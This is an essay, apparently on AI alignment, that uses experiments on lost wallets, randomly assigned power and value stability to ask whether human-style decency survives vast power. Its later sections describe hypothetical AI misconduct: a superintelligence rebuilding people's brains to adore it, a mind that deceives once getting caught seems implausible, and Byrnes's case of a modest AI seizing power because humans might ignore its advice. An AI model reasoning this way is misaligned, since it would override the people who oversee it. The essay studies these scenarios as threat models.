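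People discount other people's pain very differently from money. *Social discounting of pain* describes experiments in which participants accepted pain themselves to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again, whereas discounting pain like money would have led them to let the stranger suffer. They were even willing to pay more to relieve another participant's pain than similar pain of their own. It seems that someone who is reluctant to give a stranger much money can still be very reluctant to let that stranger get hurt, a difference that a single curve for kindness would hide.

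### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Most of these studies test whether people will give something up. People can also be decent by not taking what belongs to someone else, and researchers have tested this outside the laboratory with real money. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports what happened when research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistants gave each wallet to an employee at a bank, hotel, museum, post office or police station, said they had found it on the street, and hurried out without giving contact details or asking for a receipt.

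The wallets were transparent, so employees could see the contents. Each contained a shopping list, a key, and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the local equivalent of 13.45 dollars. Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with it. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and it was not lower by a statistically significant amount in any country. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with 94.15 dollars. Across those three countries, employees reported 46 percent of the wallets without money, 61 percent of those with the smaller sum and 72 percent of those with the larger one.

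The researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, and only 18 percent correctly expected reporting to rise with the amount of money in the wallet. On average, they expected it to fall from 73 percent for wallets with no money to 55 percent for those with the most. Among 279 leading academic economists, 29 percent predicted a rise, but their average predictions were nearly flat, at 69, 69 and 66 percent as the amount increased.

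In the simple model of the shopkeeper's temptation, a person cheats when the gain is greater than the expected penalty plus her distaste for cheating. If employees' distaste were fixed, more money should have led them to keep more wallets. The results suggest that their distaste grows with the sum, often faster than the sum itself. If an employee would keep a wallet with 13.45 dollars but return one with 94.15, and the expected penalty is the same for both, her distaste for keeping the larger sum must be at least 80.70 dollars greater.

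Cohn and colleagues checked whether the risk of punishment explained the difference. Security cameras, witnesses and stricter laws on lost property didn't meaningfully change the effect of the money. Employees also weren't keeping the cash and returning only the wallet, since the wallets that the researchers collected contained more than 98 percent of the money. In surveys, people didn't expect a larger reward for returning a larger sum.

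Concern for the owner and a desire to see oneself as honest fit the evidence better. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also contained a key, which is valuable only to the owner, so some of them apparently cared about the owner. People in the surveys said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. In a University of Zurich announcement, Alain Cohn said that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a short-term gain. This is the kind of pride that Byrnes traces to imagined approval, though the experiment doesn't show where it comes from.

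The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and found a similar rate of emails to the owner. But they also measured how many wallets could be recovered, and by that measure people were much more honest than the original study had suggested. Many employees may have kept a wallet safe for its owner without emailing him. Yang and colleagues linked this to collectivism, but Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn replied that the link disappeared once they corrected an error in the statistical analysis. That dispute is about why people kept the wallets safe, so email is still an incomplete measure of honesty.

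Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, handed in 660 wallets without money in Shanghai and Beijing. Finders could contact the owner through WeChat, which most people there use every day. They reported 59.3 percent of the wallets, compared with only 7 percent of the moneyless wallets in China in the original study. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the experiments differed in several ways. They also found that some people suspected a scam. An observer who counts only emails could therefore mistake caution or an unfamiliar custom for dishonesty.

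The central result, that more money leads to more honesty, is better supported than the ranking of countries, but it also has limits. The employees were at work, where handling lost property may be part of the job. As Scientific American pointed out, the study doesn't show what passersby do with wallets they find on the street. The experiment does show that honesty can persist when the possible gain from cheating rises sevenfold, but 94 dollars is a modest temptation, and nobody has tried the experiment with a sum that would change the finder's life.

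### Decency when nobody is looking

Steven Byrnes thinks society depends on people who behave decently when nobody is watching. He argued this in an online discussion about whether people should fear powerful AIs that don't share their values. Another participant had objected that the same reasoning would make population growth frightening, because every new person also has their own values. Byrnes answered that most people care about others for their own sake. A few people are purely transactional, telling the truth when it benefits them and betraying others when it no longer does. He thought it was already damaging that about 1 percent of people are like this, and that it would be a catastrophe if 90 percent were.

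The other participant thought the world mostly runs on self-interest. He quoted Adam Smith's remark that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner because selling it benefits them. An entirely selfish baker would still sell bread and obey the law, because cheats can rarely be certain of getting away with it, and people stop trading with those who get caught. Selfish people also want laws against fraud because they don't want to be defrauded. In his view, we already live in something close to the world Byrnes fears. If the remaining altruism disappeared, charitable giving might fall from 3 percent of national income to nothing, but people would still have to trade and obey the law.

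Byrnes agreed that the butcher and the baker work mainly for money, but argued that employers, colleagues and business partners have to trust one another to act with some integrity when no one is watching. Even fraud depends on that trust, because a swindler can succeed only where people usually expect honesty. A shopkeeper can leave rakes on the pavement if one customer in a hundred would steal them when her back is turned. If ninety in a hundred would, she has to lock everything up and watch her own assistant at the till, and every business she buys from has to do the same.

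The defender of self-interest and his opponent disagree less about familiar people than they seem to, because he counts concern for family and friends as selfish and excludes only concern for complete strangers. So he doesn't deny that the shopkeeper loves her sister. He also concedes that selfish people have no reason to tell the truth about things nobody will discover.

The lost wallets are a fairly good test of that last case, and the results support Byrnes. The employees could be nearly certain that keeping the money was safe, yet in three countries they reported most of the wallets that contained money. Someone who thinks people act out of self-interest could answer that honesty is a habit people form because it benefits them in repeated dealings with neighbors and customers, and that they don't stop to calculate when a stranger hands them a wallet. That is plausible, but honesty learned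 among people who can retaliate has still generalized if it carries over to a stranger who can't.

Self-interest probably explains most everyday trade, as Byrnes accepts. Decency still matters, because laws and reputations work much better when only a few people are looking for a way around them. The exchange doesn't establish how many selfish people a society could tolerate, and Byrnes's figures of 1 and 90 percent leave most of the range open.

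### Ordinary life among rough equals

The evidence suggests that in ordinary life, among people of roughly equal power, most people care a good deal about those close to them and somewhat about acquaintances. Many are honest with strangers even when they could safely cheat, and some people are reliably more cooperative than others. But far fewer people may help when they are in a hurry, and people can fail to notice that someone needs help.

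The seminarian and the bank clerk each had power over a stranger, but only for a few minutes and over one small matter. Afterwards they went back to living among people who could refuse to deal with them, report them or dismiss them. None of these experiments removed those restraints, so none can show how much people's decency depends on them.

Kindness to familiar people can also carry over unchanged to a new situation and still cause harm. Hardly anyone will object if the shopkeeper uses her own 75 dollars to favor her sister over a distant acquaintance. But if she shows the same loyalty as chair of the traders' association, she gives her sister the best stall in the market, and traders she barely knows lose their fair chance at it.

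## Values under vast power

If the shopkeeper gives her sister the best stall, the other traders can complain, vote her out of the chair or move to another town's market. If she became powerful enough, they could do none of these things, however much they hated what she did, and she could pursue whatever she cares about much further than anyone with a hardware shop could.

People can lose pushback without gaining reach, or gain reach without losing pushback. A night nurse alone with a confused patient faces almost no pushback, but she can't change anything beyond the ward. A minister who redesigns a country's schools affects millions of children, but courts, newspapers and voters can stop her. In the simple model of temptation, the shopkeeper cheats when *g* > *p* × *c* + *v*, where *g* is what she stands to gain, *p* × *c* is the expected penalty and *v* is her dislike of cheating. Losing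 pushback reduces *p* × *c* to zero, so only *v* still restrains her. Greater reach can raise *g*. It also lets someone who feels no temptation do great harm by pursuing a sincere ideal to its limit, a danger the model leaves out.

Everyday kindness doesn't show how people would act if they had far more at stake or no longer lived among equals. Even the employees who could safely have kept a lost wallet had little at stake and still lived among equals.

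### Decency among equals

In 2022, Turner and Pope presented human kindness as evidence for alignment research and met the objection that people are decent partly because they have similar amounts of power. A child who grabs a toy from another child of the same size may get hit, and neighbors stop dealing with an adult who cheats them. If people learn to cooperate because others can punish them when they don't, a mind far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to learn to cooperate.

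Turner and Pope wanted to start from how values form. A balance of power can affect a child's values only through what happens to her, such as being hit or facing another child's anger, and what her brain then reinforces. Once researchers know which experiences lead a child to care about others, they can ask whether only equals can provide them. A parent or a developer might provide them too.

This is a good reply to the claim that only equals can teach someone to care, but a weaker one to the worry that people need equals to keep caring. If Byrnes is right that a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, the shopkeeper's fairness could fade after she takes over the valley, however well she learned it as a girl.

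There are also familiar counterexamples, in which people care about beings that have no power over them. Most parents look after their baby, though it can't punish them if they don't. An owner may pay for a spaniel's operation, though the dog can't make them do so. Animal advocates go further and work for pigs and hens that they may never meet and that can't help them in return.

But these people still live among equals. Neighbors and courts watch how parents treat their children, and an animal advocate usually has friends who admire her for it. The examples show that people can care for those without power, but not whether they would still care if nobody's opinion could affect them. Parents and pet owners also respond to faces, voices and soft fur, and many pet owners buy cheap pork. The advocates are the best evidence, though they are a small minority.

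### A slim chance of getting caught

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time over whether honesty and helpfulness depend on a slim chance of getting caught. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents this question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist begins with a theory, held by some of Byrnes's colleagues, that people mostly act to gain prestige and deceive themselves about this motive. Byrnes thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe, but he accepts that the motive is real. A superintelligence with that motive could brainwash people into adoring it instead of earning their admiration, then alter their brains so they could feel more adulation than any human ever has.

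The pessimist then uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but only because that seems at least faintly possible. A much more capable mind could make plans in which getting caught was so implausible that the thought never came up, and then nothing would hold it back. If so, the desire for approval can produce cooperation among people who can catch and shame one another, but it can't make a superintelligence kind to humans.

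The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to someone who can't react. They may try to behave as a cartoon character would approve of, or as Jesus would. Nobody who does this is tempted to brainwash the cartoon character, who doesn't exist. (The cartoon is the better example, since a believer may think that Jesus really is watching.)

The optimist also examines the shame more closely. Byrnes dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he's right, he is hardly bothered by contradicting someone in public, even though he knows that person will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, the public disagreement should bother him more than the lie. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct, because he takes pride in being both, and that being both matters to him in private too.

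This is the introspection of one man, Byrnes, who says he is more neurotic than most people. But it is the right kind of evidence, because it uses cases in which fear and pride would lead to different feelings. The difference between fear and pride matters a great deal for anyone with power, because a ruthless agent that only fears getting caught will wait until it has a plan that can't fail.

The pessimist's last argument is that pride may need occasional contact with reality. People go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who in his view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great but not absolute power in Singapore, though historical examples can support either side. The optimist also suggests that the need for contact might depend on an adjustable setting in the brain, which engineers could change in an AI. The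 pessimist doubts this, because an AI whose desires stop updating has other problems.

Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can withstand extreme imbalances of power, but "it's not automatic". They need a certain kind of setup, and he favors the desire-first route to pride, which starts from a person's own dislike of confusion. He admits that this looks convoluted as a plan for building a safe AI, and his pessimist is terrified of relying on it under unprecedented imbalances of power.

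The shopkeeper's case suggests why the way a person comes to hold a value might matter. Suppose she is proud of her honesty because her customers admire it. Once she owns every shop in the valley, people have good reason to praise whatever she does, so their approval no longer depends on her honesty. If her pride came from her own dislike of muddle and trickery, flattery would have less effect on her honesty. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many people have that kind of pride, or how long it lasts when no one can contradict them.

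### Experiments that assign power

Observing people who already hold power can't show how it changed them, because those who sought power may already have been ruthless. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did so with variants of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others have to accept the decision.

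In their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous choice that affected followers in the same room. A leader with one follower could accept the default split of 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take an extra 50 and leave the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders could also take an extra 150, which left the follower with 180 fewer. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss.

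The chance that a leader would take extra points rose with both kinds of power:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| **One follower** | 39% | 59% |
| **Three followers** | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions. Before assigning roles, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should choose. Only 3 percent picked the selfish option, and the researchers announced the results to everyone. After five rounds, they gave 72 leaders two more followers, and after ten rounds they gave the same leaders the very selfish fourth option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

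Most leaders had said at the start that a responsible leader wouldn't take the selfish option. Among them, 47 percent of the low-power leaders never took a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of the high-power leaders. Giving leaders extra followers made little difference, but giving them the fourth option made a large one. High-power leaders had a 20 percent chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of the first stage, 25 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third.

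Several weeks earlier, the leaders had filled in a personality questionnaire. Those who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but they too became more selfish as they gained power. Selfishness rose most among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

Real people lose real money in these experiments, which makes them much better evidence than questions about imaginary situations. The experiments varied how many people a leader could affect and how much the leader could take, but not whether the leader faced pushback. Even in the low-power groups, every leader was anonymous and every follower was passive. So the most relevant figure may be that 53 percent of the low-power leaders broke their own stated standard at least once in ten rounds, with no extra followers or temptation.

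Another, less sinister explanation for the effect of extra followers in the first experiment is that a leader might find it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. The total loss stayed the same, so when the leader took 50 points, each of three followers lost only 20, while a single follower lost 60. The fourth option tripled the possible gain and may have made the third option look moderate.

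More money made people more honest in the wallet experiment and less honest in this one. Keeping a wallet can feel like stealing because it has an owner, whereas the leaders were choosing from options the experimenters had written. Perhaps *v* grows with the stakes only when people recognize what they are doing as theft. If so, the danger grows when power lets someone write the options, as the shopkeeper does when she helps draft the rules on overcharging.

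In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and her colleagues report that feeling powerful made people act more selfishly if they had a weak "moral identity" and less selfishly if they had a strong one. Moral identity here means how important traits such as being caring, fair or generous are to someone's sense of self.

In an experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, DeCelles and her colleagues asked some of 102 undergraduates to write about a time they had felt powerful, and others to write about an ordinary day. Each student could then take between zero and ten points from a pool of 500 that they supposedly shared with other people. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those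 who had written about power, students with low moral identity scores took 7.5 points and students with high scores took about 5.5. The researchers think that feeling powerful made the high scorers more aware of the moral side of the choice and the low scorers less aware of it.

A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern for assertiveness. More assertive people were more likely to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if they had weak moral identities, and less likely if they had strong ones. Smithsonian Magazine concludes that power heightens people's existing ethical tendencies rather than corrupting them.

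The study can't support a claim that strong, because the students only remembered having power, and none of them could control anyone else's share. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real power and found that honest people behaved better at first but also got worse. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since moral identity and a questionnaire score for honesty are different measures, but the experiment with real power deserves more weight.

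Experiments that use essays about power have also replicated poorly. An influential 2006 paper by Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that powerful people are worse at taking other people's perspectives. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one replication attempt, from a large project called Many Labs 3, as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tried again in person and online. Only their American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.33, so the results are compatible with an effect in either direction.

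*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern* reports three preregistered studies. The researchers expected people who felt powerful to care less about their reputations, but found no overall evidence that they did. This is mildly reassuring, though people who only feel powerful for a short time still have reputations to lose.

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the method in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*. In four experiments on confidence, disobedience and unethical behavior, the effect of recalling an episode of power depended on how easily people could bring it to mind, and sometimes shrank or even reversed. They suggest that this explains some of the failed replications, and it may. But if the effect of an essay depends on how hard it was to think of something to write, these experiments are weak evidence of what people do when they control an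 army or a monopoly.

### Changed, revealed or selected

When a powerful person behaves badly, power may have changed her, revealed what she was already like, or gone to someone who was ruthless from the start. In the model of temptation, power changes the shopkeeper if it lowers *v*. It reveals her if *v* stays the same but the gain from cheating now exceeds it. The third explanation is selection, where traders with a low *v* were more likely to get the job.

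Selection alone can make ruthlessness much more common among the powerful than among everyone else. Suppose one trader in ten is ruthless, and ruthless traders are five times as likely as other traders to become chair. Then about 36 percent of chairs will be ruthless, even if holding the office changes nobody. Someone who looked only at chairs would greatly overestimate how likely an ordinary trader would be to use the same power ruthlessly.

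Selection may also favor decent people. Dorf on Law's *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016) summarizes the psychologist Dacher Keltner's view that people who care about others are more likely to gain power in many settings. That makes sense where institutions work well, since people prefer to give power to someone who will use it for everyone's benefit. But Keltner also finds that people become more self-centered once they have power. If he is right, choosing a kind leader offers only limited protection, which fits what happened to the honest leaders in the Swiss experiment.

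*Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, holds that power can profoundly change people and can also free them to express themselves. Experiments rarely separate these effects. The Swiss leaders received their power at random, so selection can't explain why the high-power group was more selfish. But a leader who refused 50 extra points and later accepted 150 may have had the same values all along, with a threshold for accepting somewhere between those amounts.

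Measuring the person herself, not just her choices, would give better evidence of change. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment in which researchers told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best score for leadership. They then told half of them that they would be the boss of a group task and control the rewards, and the other half that they would share control equally. Everyone received the same flattery about leadership, so it can't explain any difference between the groups. Still, a student who has just become boss may agree with grand statements about herself for an hour without changing in any lasting way.

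Anyone deciding whether to give the shopkeeper power should care whether power only reveals people's values or changes them, even if the people living under her rule may not. If power only reveals values, a large enough temptation beforehand would expose the problem. But if power changes them, she could pass every honest test on the day she takes over and still be dangerous ten years later.

### Fragile values

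Someone whom power neither tempted nor changed might still be dangerous, because she could pursue her sincere values much further than anyone had before. Yudkowsky argues that human value is "fragile", meaning that a future missing even one important part of it may be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* gives some of Yudkowsky's examples. A civilization that didn't dislike boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in machines that simulate a good life. A civilization without consciousness could have everything else that seems to make a future flourish, but nobody would be there to enjoy it.

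The researcher Katja Grace replies that these kinds of error are unusual. By the same argument, human faces would be fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks human. But programs that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Her point is a good one, because whether value is fragile in practice depends on which mistakes learners make.

The more general argument is called extremal Goodhart. Two measures can agree closely in ordinary cases but diverge when someone pushes one of them to an extreme. Carlsmith explains that a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space of possible outcomes than people ever encounter. If the two measures are unrelated in that larger space, the outcome that scores highest on one will be only average on the other, and the average arrangement of matter in the universe has nobody in it.

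Similarly, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that human moralities mostly agree in everyday life, which he calls "Mediocristan", but diverge at extremes. Under nearly all of them, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people built them to fit the same familiar cases. He compares them to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and then split, one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs. Taken to its extreme, utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious morality might put everyone in giant cubes of semiprecious stone to sing songs of praise.

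In discussions of AI risk, a "paperclipper" is an AI that turns everything into something worthless, such as paperclips. Carlsmith asks why people wouldn't also be paperclippers to one another, if a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups read the same blogs and think in much the same way, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Even two classical utilitarians might favor slightly different kinds of perfect pleasure, and each might regard the other's universe as wasted. Many people also want things mainly for themselves and their families, so their ideal worlds differ from the start.

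A person also changes a little whenever she reads a book or falls in love, so by the same argument she shouldn't trust herself next year. The only safe dictator would be the person she is now. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky does too, but Carlsmith uses it to show that the argument needs some limit. One possible limit is that people would agree on reflection, which nobody has tested. Another is that small differences don't always become large ones. Carlsmith says much more explanation is needed of when the correlation breaks down, and we can start with a small calculation.

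### When a small difference becomes a large one

Suppose the shopkeeper can choose among many possible futures for the valley. Let *V* be how good a future is for her neighbor, and let *U* be how good it is by her own standards. They share most of their values, but she also cares about some things that he doesn't, and *X* is what these add to her score. Then

*U* = *V* + *X*.

Assume *V* and *X* are independent and average zero across the available futures, with variances of 1 and 0.25 respectively. The correlation between her scores and his is then 0.89, so they would usually agree about which of two futures was better.

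If *V* and *X* both follow normal distributions, the average value of *V* among futures that she scores at *u* is

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = 1/(1 + 0.25) × *u* = 0.8*u*.

The fraction is the share of the variance in the shopkeeper's scores that comes from values her neighbor shares. The formula has no upper limit, so the better she does by her standards, the better he can expect to do by his. If she picks her favorite from any number of futures, he does 89 percent as well on average as he would if he picked. In this case, a small difference in values leaves him somewhat worse off but never ruins him.

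Now change only the shape of *X*. Let its density be proportional to 1/(1 + 4*x*²)², which also has an average of zero and a variance of 0.25. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much less rare than in a normal distribution. The correlation between *U* and *V* is still 0.89, but her neighbor's prospects are very different:

| Her score, *U* | His expected score if *X* is normal | His expected score if *X* is heavy-tailed |
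|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

With a heavy-tailed *X*, the neighbor does best when she reaches a score of about 3. As her score rises further, his expected score falls back toward zero, the average. A future could score 10 with a *V* of 8 and an *X* of 2, but a *V* of 8 is eight standard deviations from the average and practically never happens. An *X* close to 10 is also very rare, but much more likely. So nearly all futures that score 10 do so because *X* is large, and knowing the total reveals almost nothing about *V*.

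The worry therefore depends on which part of her values has the heavier tail. If it is the part she shares with her neighbor, his prospects keep improving as hers do. His prospects collapse if she wants something he doesn't care about and can get it on an enormous scale. A preference for green shutters can't do much harm, because she has nothing more to gain once every shutter in the valley is green. A wish for gratitude could do a lot of harm if she were able to manufacture it. In the shop, gratitude and good service go together because customers thank her when she has helped them. Byrnes's superintelligence instead rebuilds people's brains so that they can adore it more, which creates a future with a huge *X* and very little *V*.

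At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed version is slightly better for the neighbor than the normal one, so years of living side by side would give him no warning. The same record of agreement fits both columns of the table, which seriously limits what we can learn from everyday kindness about behavior under vast power.

How bad the collapse is depends on what an average future is like. If the shopkeeper can only choose among ways of running a market, the average is probably tolerable. If she can rearrange all the matter in the galaxy, the average future is lifeless. The result may also be worse than average, because *V* and *X* may compete for the same land and money, whereas the model assumes they are independent. For example, a ruler who covers farmland with monuments to herself leaves her subjects hungrier than a ruler chosen at random would.

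### What could limit the push

In the heavy-tailed case, the neighbor is better off if something stops the shopkeeper at around 3. In ordinary life, pushback from other people often does this long before anyone's values reach an extreme, so losing it is especially dangerous when someone also has great reach.

Carlsmith thinks plenty of people would create a much better future than a paperclip-maximizing AI would, but he is wary of judging either people or AIs mainly by how much we would like the universe they would create as dictators. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances keep any one of them from having unlimited power. On this view, alignment depends as much on the balance of power as on values.

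He also warns that having several rival powers is not enough if none of them cares about people. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, their power may be balanced, but everyone could still be dead. Somebody with good values needs enough power to protect what they value, though not enough to rule. That seems right, and it means that neither human decency nor checks and balances is sufficient alone.

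People might also have little use for vast power once their wants are met. If the shopkeeper wants one good shop and an evening with her spaniel, more power gives her little that she wants. Carlsmith mentions the hope that people's selfish wants would "saturate" like this. But he points out that if this solves the problem for humans, developers might be able to give an AI wants that saturate too. A reader of Byrnes's *Notes* proposed a similar idea, an AI so averse to risk that it would prefer a modest, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world.

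Byrnes answered that an agent with modest wants may still seize power to stay safe. Suppose a rival AI is about to destroy everyone, including a cautious AI with modest wants. The cautious AI can rebel and deal with the rival itself, with a 50 percent chance of success, or it can give humans honest advice, which will save everyone only if they follow it. If they are less than 50 percent likely to follow it, rebelling is more likely to stop the rival. Likewise, a shopkeeper who would be happy with one shop might take over the whole valley if she were sure a swindler would otherwise ruin it.

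The remaining limit is virtue. Someone who refuses to coerce people won't strap them into pleasure machines, however much she wants them to be happy. Byrnes's pessimist fears that she would still bring about the same result, only more slowly. She would follow her society's norms at every step but keep shifting them slightly because she wants people to be happy, until after several generations the machines were normal and nobody objected. She need not intend this, since human cultures also drift with local incentives without anyone planning it.

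The optimist replies that a far-sighted agent who cares about virtue would notice the effects of her own influence and judge them wrong. A single ruler can also plan to avoid the drift that occurs in cultures because no one is in charge of them. She could see treating people well now and leaving them a good future as parts of the same life story, so that the two aims support each other. The pessimist answers that these aims will sometimes conflict, and that she may not care enough about the distant future when they do.

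Byrnes thinks the slow route is a real danger but not inevitable, and that much depends on getting the balance between sympathy and virtue right. The optimist's case also requires the ruler to notice that she is drifting. In the valley, the people most likely to tell her are the traders who can no longer vote against her.

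## How robustness could be measured

The traders in the valley can't tell how much power has changed the shopkeeper unless someone recorded how she behaved before she had it. Even with good records, they might disagree, because at least four quantities could count as robustness.

### Four ways to score the same people

Suppose five traders each receive 100 coins and decide how many to share with someone who has none. While they have little power, they share 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Then each gains control of more of the market, and they share 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5, listed in the same order.

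Comparing each trader with her earlier self can show whether the level of sharing has changed. Everyone now shares half as much, so the average falls from 30 to 15.

Researchers can also compare the traders with one another. The traders' ranking from most to least generous hasn't changed, and the correlation between the two sets of numbers is 1. Psychologists call this rank-order stability. A researcher could truthfully report that generosity was perfectly stable, even though the people who depend on it get half as much.

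The average can also stay the same while the order reverses. If the first trader went from 50 to 10, the last went from 10 to 50, and the others swapped places in the same way, the average would stay at 30 and the correlation would be −1. Anyone who had made the first trader chair because of his generosity would have ended up with the least generous of the five. This is why the earlier calculation about the most caring person in a thousand needed both *ρ* (the order) and *d* (the fall in the average).

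One measure is the share of people who cross a harmful threshold. If a person needs 20 coins to eat, one trader in five leaves someone hungry at first, and three in five do later. If 5 coins were enough, nobody would go hungry in either case, even though the average halved.

One possible measure of robustness is the worst case that a deliberate search can find. For example, suppose a sixth trader shares 60 coins both before and after. She also controls the dam above the valley, and she would open it if someone showed her a well-forged order from the governor.

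| | Five traders | With the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| **Average shared** | 30, then 15 | 35, then 22.5 |
| **Correlation of the order** | 1 | 1 |
| **Share who leave someone hungry** | 20%, then 60% | 17%, then 50% |
| **Worst case** | Someone gets 5 coins | The valley floods |

Including the sixth trader makes the group look more robust on the average and the threshold, and does not change the stability of the order. The record of sharing contains no sign of the dam. To find that danger, someone has to ask what each person controls and then look for what would make her misuse it.

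A charity that depends on the traders' gifts mainly needs to know the level of giving. A committee choosing a chair also needs to know how the candidates rank. Someone choosing a guard for the dam should care almost entirely about the worst case.

### What questionnaires find over the years

Most long-term evidence about adults' values comes from questionnaires built around a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence and universalism, which concern the welfare of others, form "self-transcendence". Achievement and power, on the opposite side of the circle, form "self-enhancement".

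*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. How people ranked relative to one another on each value was fairly stable, with rank-order correlations averaging 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. But the average importance of both self-transcendence and power rose, although Schwartz's theory treats the two as opposed.

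Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and called the participants' value priorities "highly stable". A later review of the same study called the stability moderate, so it is safer to rely on the numbers than on either description.

A Dutch panel provides a longer record, covering all of Schwartz's ten values except tradition. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used the answers of 1,599 people who completed all seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Over the 12 years, the rank-order correlation averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. For benevolence it was 0.45, so a person whose benevolence score was the highest in a thousand in 2008, 3.1 standard deviations above average, could expect to score only about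 1.4 above average in 2020.

Much of that decline is probably noise. The correlation between 2008 and 2009 was only 0.53, and few people can have changed their values that much in a year. If we assume that nobody's values changed in the first year, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a corrected 12-year stability of about 0.83. The same correction gives 0.84 for power, so power may not be less stable than other values. Leijen and colleagues also measured power with a single item, "social recognition", which is very different from control over other people.

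They also compared each person's ranking of the values in 2008 with that person's ranking in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.61 but ranged from 1.00 to −0.97, so at least one person's priorities almost completely reversed. Average levels changed most among the youngest generation, who came to care more about benevolence and universalism and less about power.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analyzed the same panel with looser inclusion rules, which gave them 10,860 people. Universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over the 11 years. About half of the variation in scores was within individuals over time, which they took as evidence that adults' values change. But within-person variation also includes the effects of bad moods and misread questions. Differences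 in people's steady trends explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation, so most of the within-person variation was not a lasting move in one direction.

Both Dutch studies subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings, because Schwartz's theory concerns the relative importance of values. Suppose a woman rates helping others 7 and her own comfort 5, and ten years later rates them 5 and 3. Her adjusted scores are +1 and −1 both times, so they can't show whether she now cares less about everything, including other people. Smallenbroek and Stanciu also analyzed the unadjusted ratings and found that people rated all the values lower when unemployment was higher. This could mean that hard times weaken people's values, or just that gloomy people give lower ratings.

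Germans show a similar drift with age. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analyzed an 18-year panel of 1,209 peace activists and sympathizers and a 26-year panel representing the general population. In both, self-transcendence became more important as people got older and self-enhancement less so. This is encouraging, but the researchers measured self-enhancement in the second panel by how much people cared about career success and being able to afford things, and someone can lose interest in both while still enjoying power over others.

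The robustness claim is more about changes in circumstances than the passing of years. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found an average change of about a third of a standard deviation, though they considered a single overall figure unreliable because the studies varied so much. War and terrorist attacks had the largest effect, about 0.94, on the values of security, conformity and tradition. Time alone was associated with a change of 0.37 in self-transcendence, slightly more than the 0.31 associated with education, so a student who changes at university might have changed as much without going.

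The events in this meta-analysis included emigration, a new baby, a first job and an economic crisis, but not a rise to high office. Even a perfect correction for noise would therefore not show how gaining great power affects a person's values.

### Caring that depends on something nobody has noticed

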